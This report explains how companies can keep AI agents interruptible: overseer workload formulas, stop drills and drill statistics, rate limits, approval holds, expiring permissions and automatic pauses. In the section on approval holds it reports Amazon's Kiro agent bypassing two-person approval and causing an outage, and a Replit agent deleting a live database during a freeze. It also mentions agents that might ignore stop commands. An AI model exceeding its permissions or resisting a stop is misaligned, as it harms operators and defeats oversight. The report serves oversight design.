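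Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula, which they apply to unmanned aircraft (UAVs):

```
  number of agents  =  neglect time ÷ attention time  +  1
                    =  30 ÷ 10  +  1
                    =  4
```

If each agent can run alone for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention, the overseer can look after three others while the first one runs, but will have no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Seventy per cent of the 40-minute cycle is 28 minutes, which is enough for only two agents.

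The formula also assumes that the agents need attention in turn. In practice, two may need it together, and one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time to the attention time. If running and attention times both vary at random around their averages, the results are:

| Agents per overseer | Average wait for attention | Number the corrected formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 minutes | 3.4 |
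| 3 | 5.9 minutes | 2.9 |
| 4 | 10.4 minutes | 2.5 |

Four agents would create so much waiting that the formula no longer allows four. Three just fail, and two pass.

Even this leaves out the time before an operator notices a problem, which was the longest wait in an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell. They had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on attack missions. Once an operator turned to an aircraft, dealing with its problem took 82 seconds on average. An aircraft queued behind another waited 35 seconds, but one whose problem the operator had not noticed waited 264 seconds. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

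The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The worst results came with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, the company should record how long each problem goes unattended, because a queue calculation leaves that time out.

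Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, had people search mazes with simulated robots. They first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at a random location, giving it a goal, and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. In practice, the robots ran without attention for much less time than this. People redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead, and often gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with harder ones.

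*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) calculates how many robots a person can manage using both the time a robot can work alone and the time the person thinks it can. It reports that the two most common models, which don't separate these times, overestimate the number. The more the two times differ, the further the actual number falls below what the robots' abilities would allow. A company that times its agent without an overseer is therefore measuring an upper limit on the tolerable delay.

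Olsen and Wood then tried a more direct measurement. They gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were moving at once:

| What the robot did at an obstacle | Average number moving |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 1.5 |
| Bounced off and tried to continue | 2.9 |
| Planned a way round nearby obstacles | 5.1 |

The same test could work for AI agents, but the company would have to count only those doing acceptable work, because an agent that is corrupting records also looks busy.

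A model's time horizon on a published benchmark is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that this is not how long the agent can safely run unattended. Many uses need a success rate well above half, and real work is messier than the benchmark's tasks.

An average neglect time also doesn't show how often an agent fails early. If an agent's performance drops at random moments, after 30 minutes on average, the earlier formula for outdated reports applies. The overseer would then have to check about every three minutes to find the agent still working acceptably nine times in ten.

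### A drill for stopping an AI agent

The planted attacks described earlier test a monitor, but not whether a reviewer then stops a running agent in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, which covers work up to August 2026, finds more convincing evidence that agents can act in new ways than that anyone can verify their work or recover from their mistakes. A company can get some of that evidence for its own loop by running drills:

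1. State the task and the standard. For the company in the worked case, this could be to stop the agent within 90 minutes of the start of a fault, in at least 95% of faults.
2. Build a harmless fault. A simple program can corrupt a test copy of the records at the same rate as a real fault and send its edits through the live monitor. This is safer than getting an agent to misbehave, since some of Anthropic's models reached real systems during evaluations.
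3. Choose the times at random, including evenings and the ends of shifts. Staff should know that drills happen, but not when.
4. Hold the drill's alert for a set extra time before the reviewer gets it. The alert should keep its original timestamp, as a late alert would in real use, and the software must never hold a real one.
5. Record when the program actually stops, even if the deadline has passed, and plot the share stopped in time against the added delay.

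The company's present loop already misses the deadline for about 26% of faults, so adding delay would only show how much worse it could get. Suppose the company instead tests a version in which these alerts skip the queue. It runs 20 drills at each added delay, with these invented results:

| Added delay | Stopped in time | Share expected from the earlier timings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | Almost 100% |
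| 20 minutes | 20 of 20 | Almost 100% |
| 40 minutes | 19 of 20 | 98% |
| 60 minutes | 17 of 20 | 86% |
| 70 minutes | 12 of 20 | 62% |

The last column assumes that detection always takes 9.2 minutes and that review times vary around ten minutes. By that calculation, the share falls to 95% at an added delay of about 50 minutes. If results in the drills had been much worse than expected, the likely reason would be that people behave differently when an alert is old, which the calculation does not account for. For example, a reviewer who sees an alert from an hour ago may assume that a colleague has dealt with it.

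With 50 minutes of added delay, the loop takes 70 minutes on average, the same as the company's present loop. But it misses the deadline for 5% of faults, compared with 26% for the present loop, because the added delay is constant, while queueing delay varies. A limit found with a constant delay therefore can't be compared with the average of a variable one. If the real delay will vary, the drills should draw each added delay at random from the waits in the company's logs.

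A recent experiment on chatbots shows how to isolate the effect of delay in such a test. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a language model to begin each answer. Each person had the same delay throughout, and once an answer began, it appeared at the same speed for everyone. Pilot trials confirmed that people could tell the three delays apart. The delay barely changed how people used the model, but those who waited only two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Opinions and behaviour can respond differently to delay, so the company should count successful stops rather than ask reviewers which delay feels acceptable.

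### How many drills are enough

A few successful drills prove little. The company's current loop, which fails for about one fault in four, would still have a 22% chance of passing five drills in a row.

If each drill has the same chance p of failure and the drills are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n drills is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

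```
  (1 − p)ⁿ  =  0.05

  n × ln(1 − p)  =  ln(0.05)  ≈  −3

  p  ≈  3 ÷ n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

Twenty successes out of 20 therefore leave a failure rate of up to about 15% (14% by the exact formula). Even the best rows of the invented results do not establish the 95% standard. The company could use small groups of drills to find roughly where the trouble starts, then run a large group at one delay below that point. Any failure raises the number needed:

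| Failures seen | Drills needed to show a failure rate below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The company has to set the number of drills in advance. If it kept running drills until the results looked good enough, it would eventually get good results by chance.

The drills also have to be independent. Sixty drills with one fault and one reviewer mostly show how that reviewer handles that fault, and by the tenth the reviewer will probably recognise it. Ten drills in one afternoon may all succeed because the queue happened to be short. The company should spread the drills over different days, reviewers and kinds of fault.

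At one drill per working day, 59 drills take about 12 weeks and 299 take more than a year. Running many more each day through the ordinary queue would disturb the loop. Ten drills in an eight-hour day would raise flagged cases from five an hour to 6.25, more than the reviewer can handle.

### Where drills can mislead

As in the test of understanding time, people may do better than they normally would because they expect a fault. Random timing reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. But if drills are so frequent that nearly every fault a reviewer finds is a drill, they may respond slowly to a real one. The reviewer should therefore have to send the stop command before finding out whether the fault was real.

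Motivation also affects the results. Some of Olsen and Wood's early participants collected their payment without trying hard, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes, and people then kept considerably more robots moving. A drill that managers watch closely is more like the race. It shows what the reviewer can do with full effort, and performance in ordinary work may be worse.

Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones, because the person who designs them has to think of them first. A program that corrupts records in an obvious pattern will set off the monitor sooner than a subtle mistake would. The company can copy the details of past incidents and have someone who does not know the monitor's rules invent the rest. It should also report results separately for each kind of fault, since 59 successes with sudden faults are little evidence about gradual ones. When a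 real fault occurs, the company can compare its detection and review times with those in the drills.

Unlike a simple program, a real agent might keep running after a stop command or leave other processes behind. The company therefore also needs to send the command to the real agent from time to time, during ordinary harmless work, and check that the agent and everything it started have stopped.

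Finally, the results go out of date as the system changes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats an agent's performance as a joint property of the model, the software around it, its surroundings and whoever gives it work. Olsen and Wood's experiments show how much a single change can matter. When they reduced the density of obstacles from 35% to 22%, the number of route-planning robots that people kept moving rose from 5.1 to 9.1. When they made the bouncing robots five times faster, the number fell from 4.4 to 1.6.

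If the company replaces the model behind its agent, faults may spread at a different speed and look different to the monitor. The company can probably keep its measurement of how long the stop command takes, but earlier successful drills no longer count towards the 59. A company that changes models every two months has time for about 40 drills at one per working day. Even if all 40 succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 7%. To show a rate below 5%, the company would have to run more drills each day and pay for more reviewers during that period.

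## Changing the system when the loop is too slow

A company that fails its own drills can shorten the loop, or it can change the agent's operating conditions so that a slow loop is good enough. Railways do both. As Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how the law halts dangerous machines, no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake. A speed limit can still ensure that the train can stop before it hits anything.

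### Slowing the agent

The company in the worked case could limit its agent to ten edits a minute instead of 20. If the damage spreads only through the agent's own edits, it will then double every 30 minutes and take 180 minutes to reach 6,400 records. The monitor still needs about 184 actions to detect the fault, so the detection delay also doubles, to 18.4 minutes. If the number of alerts stays the same, the queue and review still take an hour on average:

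```
  time left for queue and review  =  180 − 18.4 − 1  =  160.6 minutes

  chance of missing the deadline  =  exp(−160.6 ÷ 60)  =  7%
```

The share of late stops falls from 26% to 7%. It would probably fall further, because an agent that makes half as many edits should also set off fewer alerts. If flagged cases fell to 2.5 an hour, the queue and review would take 17 minutes on average, and late stops would almost disappear.

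A rate limit can also make things worse. Suppose another program copies bad records on its own schedule, so the damage spreads as fast as before. The deadline stays at 90 minutes, but detection takes twice as long, and the share of late stops rises to 31%. The company should therefore find out how the damage spreads before it slows the agent.

Slower growth also helps with steering. At half speed, proportional repairs can control the fault with a delay of up to 43.3 minutes, rather than 21.6, but that is still less than the average wait in the company's queue.

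### Holding an action until someone approves it

Holding an action for approval removes the deadline for stopping it, but it slows the agent. If the reviewer had to approve every edit, the agent would drop from 1,200 edits an hour to six at most. Holding just one edit in a thousand would add 1.2 cases an hour to the queue. If each took as long as an ordinary case, the reviewer would receive 6.2 cases an hour and have time for only six.

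The company therefore has to choose which actions to hold for approval. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite a Singapore government framework that calls for approval in four situations: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits. They also report Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may deliberately cause approval fatigue or show reviewers summaries that look harmless.

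A hold works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. It took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes. Both agents had enough access to break the rules, so the company in the worked case should give its agent an account without permission to carry out the held actions.

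### Letting software do the checking

A second AI model can check an action much faster than a person can. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, measured how much time this takes. Their agent proposed a tool call, such as booking a flight, and a reviewing model either accepted it or sent it back with comments before it ran. They tested single calls and longer customer-service episodes of about 40 turns:

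| Time taken | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, mean | 1.27 seconds | 7.87 seconds |
| Single call, one in 20 takes longer than | 3.5 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Longer episode, mean | 159 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Longer episode, one in 20 takes longer than | 469 seconds | 988 seconds |

In return, the agent's success rate on longer episodes rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so the delays and the benefit may differ for current models.

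The company's agent makes an edit every three seconds, or 20 a minute. If each edit had to wait 6.6 seconds more for a check, the agent would slow to about six edits a minute, so the check would also act as a strict rate limit. Checking only one edit in 20 would let the agent make about 18 a minute. Ta and colleagues likewise suggest reviewing only uncertain calls when speed matters. The company would have to choose carefully which edits to check, because the check can't catch errors in the rest.

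### Keeping changes reversible

The company can instead delay the point at which a mistake becomes final. Suppose the agent works on a separate copy of the records, and software transfers each edit to the live database four hours later. Corrupted records then reach customers four hours later than before, so the live database passes the limit after 330 minutes instead of 90. The chance of a late stop falls to 0.5%, and nobody has to approve the edits. But the live records are always four hours out of date, and the reviewer has to stop the transfer as well as the agent.

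The company could also keep old versions of every record, so that it can undo damage and therefore accept more of it. But even raising the limit tenfold, to 64,000 records, adds only 50 minutes to the tolerable delay and leaves 12% of stops late.

Undoing an agent's edits can also be harder than promised, since later edits may depend on the bad ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions into chunks that software can reverse as a unit. They make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects. They give no figures for how often such reversals succeed, so a company should rehearse them.

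### Making silence stop the agent

All these arrangements, except for approval holds, let the agent carry on if the overseer does nothing. With a permission that expires, the agent has to stop unless the overseer renews it. Perez quotes an early example of this principle from the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. The guard of a stalled train placed small explosive charges on the track behind it. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed with caution, treating the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

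The company could give its agent a permission that expires after 89 minutes unless someone renews it. If the reviewer went home at 6 p.m., the agent would then stop by 7.29 p.m., whereas without the limit it might corrupt records until morning.

This protects against an absent reviewer but not an inattentive one, who may renew the permission out of habit. A proper ten-minute check every 89 minutes adds about 0.7 cases an hour to the reviewer's work, which raises the average time a case spends in the queue and under review from one hour to three. The company would need someone else to do these checks, or a shorter queue to begin with.

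Alternatively, software could renew the permission automatically as long as no flagged case had waited more than an hour. About three in ten cases now wait longer than that, so the agent would stop often, and the slow queue would cause idle time instead of corrupted records.

### Stopping first and asking afterwards

An automatic stop removes the human delay. Software pauses the agent as soon as the monitor raises an alert, and a person decides whether to restart it. In the worked case, detection takes 9.2 minutes and the stop takes one minute, by which time the fault has corrupted about 160 records.

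If the agent paused at every flagged case, it would work only 55% of the time, because these cases arise every 12 minutes on average and take ten minutes to review. The company could instead pause it only when the test for corrupted records raises an alert. False alarms occur about once every eight hours. If the reviewer takes that case next, the pause lasts 18 minutes on average, and false alarms reduce the agent's working time by 3.5%.

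Reviewing serious alerts first would help even without the automatic pause. The agent would stop after about 28 minutes on average, and only 0.3% of stops would be late. This depends on the monitor separating serious alerts from the rest. If it marked only nine in ten faults as serious and left the others in the ordinary queue, about 3% of stops would be late.

Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. They therefore want the controls to be outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system it runs on. They also recommend graded responses, which range from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it and shutting it down completely. In the worked case, software that cut the agent to a quarter of its speed at each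 fault alert would extend the remaining 80.8 minutes to 323. The reviewer would then be late for about 0.5% of faults, and the agent would keep working in the meantime.

| Change to the worked case | Quantity it changes | Late stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% | – |
| Agent runs at half speed | Available time and detection delay both double | 7% | Half as many edits |
| Edits go live after four hours | Available time rises to 330 minutes | 0.5% | Out-of-date records |
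| Agent drops to quarter speed at a fault alert | Time left after the alert rises to 323 minutes | 0.5% | Slow work during false alarms |
| Reviewer takes fault alerts first | Wait in the queue falls to about eight minutes | 0.3% | Other cases wait slightly longer |
| Agent pauses at a fault alert | Queue and review no longer delay the stop | Almost none | 3.5% of working time |

Every row assumes that the monitor raises an alert. If it misses many faults, improving it would be worth more than a quicker response.

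Someone also has to decide when the agent may restart. Perez points to the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator grounded in March 2019 after two crashes. The regulator set no date for its return, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after listing the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. The company could require that someone has found the fault, repaired the records and run the agent on a test copy. Without such conditions, a busy reviewer might just restart the agent.

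### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

Automatic stops seem to be rare in practice. Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, independently classified every incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez wrote the questions beforehand and used a fixed procedure to settle disagreements.

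AI was central in 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time | 32 |

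Perez found 632 incidents in which a stop had been possible but nobody had put one in place. In 506 of them, legal or institutional authority was missing, not technology. For agents the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 of 35 cases. But Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agents, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an agent that edits records.

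These incidents, like those Wang and colleagues studied, probably leave out most faults that someone stopped early, so the 80% figure is not a rate for AI systems in general. The two models' answers matched on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the answers matched and changed the answer in five. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. The study counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child.

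### Objections to these remedies

An automatic stop can do harm if it comes in the middle of a task. Perez recounts the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An oil train was parked on a slope, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. Firefighters responding to a fire in the locomotive shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

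The answer is to design the state the agent stops in as carefully as the stop itself. Escalators, for example, have a gentle stop for ordinary use and an abrupt one for emergencies. Herrmann distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention that lets the system resume its work. The company's agent could finish the set of linked records it is changing and then pause. If this took two more minutes, the fault would corrupt 176 records instead of 160, a small increase worth accepting for a clean stop. An abrupt stop is still better when the action in progress is the danger, such as a mass deletion.

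False alarms are another drawback. According to Perez, one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Automated reviewers raise false alarms too. The reviewer that Ta and colleagues tested repeatedly requested the results of calls that had not run yet, which caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases. Adding one instruction cut this to 8%.

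They also report that their reviewers turned between 11.7% and 14.2% of the agent's correct answers into wrong ones. This rate can't hold for the whole test. The agent was right about nine times in ten, so losing that many correct answers would have lowered its score, and the score rose. The true rate is therefore unclear, but it was not zero.

Every monitor raises some false alarms, so the company should limit the disruption each one causes. An 18-minute pause does far less harm than a fault that passes 6,400 records. If the pauses became frequent, staff would be tempted to switch them off, so the company should track how many are unnecessary.

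Undoing an agent's action does not retrieve data that has already leaked. Perez describes English court cases over private information in which judges could ban further sharing but couldn't reverse earlier disclosures. The only full protection is to act before the data leaves, which the company can do by holding outgoing transfers for approval and limiting what the agent can read. Stopping the agent late is still worthwhile because it can prevent further leaks.

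The commercial objection, that customers may prefer a competitor's faster agent, is harder to answer. Ta and colleagues accept that making single calls about six times slower may be impractical in real-time use. Not all work is urgent, though. At half speed, the company's agent could make as many edits in 16 hours as it now makes in eight, although a reviewer would have to be on duty for all 16. The company can also run the agent at full speed until the monitor raises an alert, or check only its riskiest actions.

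Bengio and colleagues argue that doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back adoption, so safeguards could help sales. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but their paper gives no figures for how much speed customers would give up. If a competitor's agent is faster and rarely fails, there will probably still be pressure to remove a rate limit.

### Choosing a remedy for each task

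An overseer who is trying to find the right setting for an agent can use a kind of intervention that Herrmann describes, in which the user changes a threshold or rule for a limited time and the system then returns to normal by itself. An overseer who tightened the agent's rules for an afternoon would not have to remember to loosen them. The change should last longer than the loop delay, or it will lapse before its effects are visible. Temporary changes suit this task better than approval holds and automatic stops, which do little to help find the right setting.

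| Overseer's task | What delay does | Suitable remedies | Remedies that help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | The agent sits idle, and the facts behind the decision go out of date | Hold only irreversible, high-stakes or outgoing actions; let software check the rest; recheck the main facts just before the action runs | Slowing the agent; a faster stop command |
| Steer the agent | Corrections overshoot, or errors outgrow them | Send follow-up reports past the queue; make smaller or temporary corrections; slow the agent if errors grow; predict the present state from dated reports | Approval holds; automatic stops |
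| Stop the agent | The stop comes after the harm | Pause automatically at serious alerts; put those alerts first; let permissions expire; slow the agent; delay the point at which changes become final | Faster review, if the harm takes only seconds |
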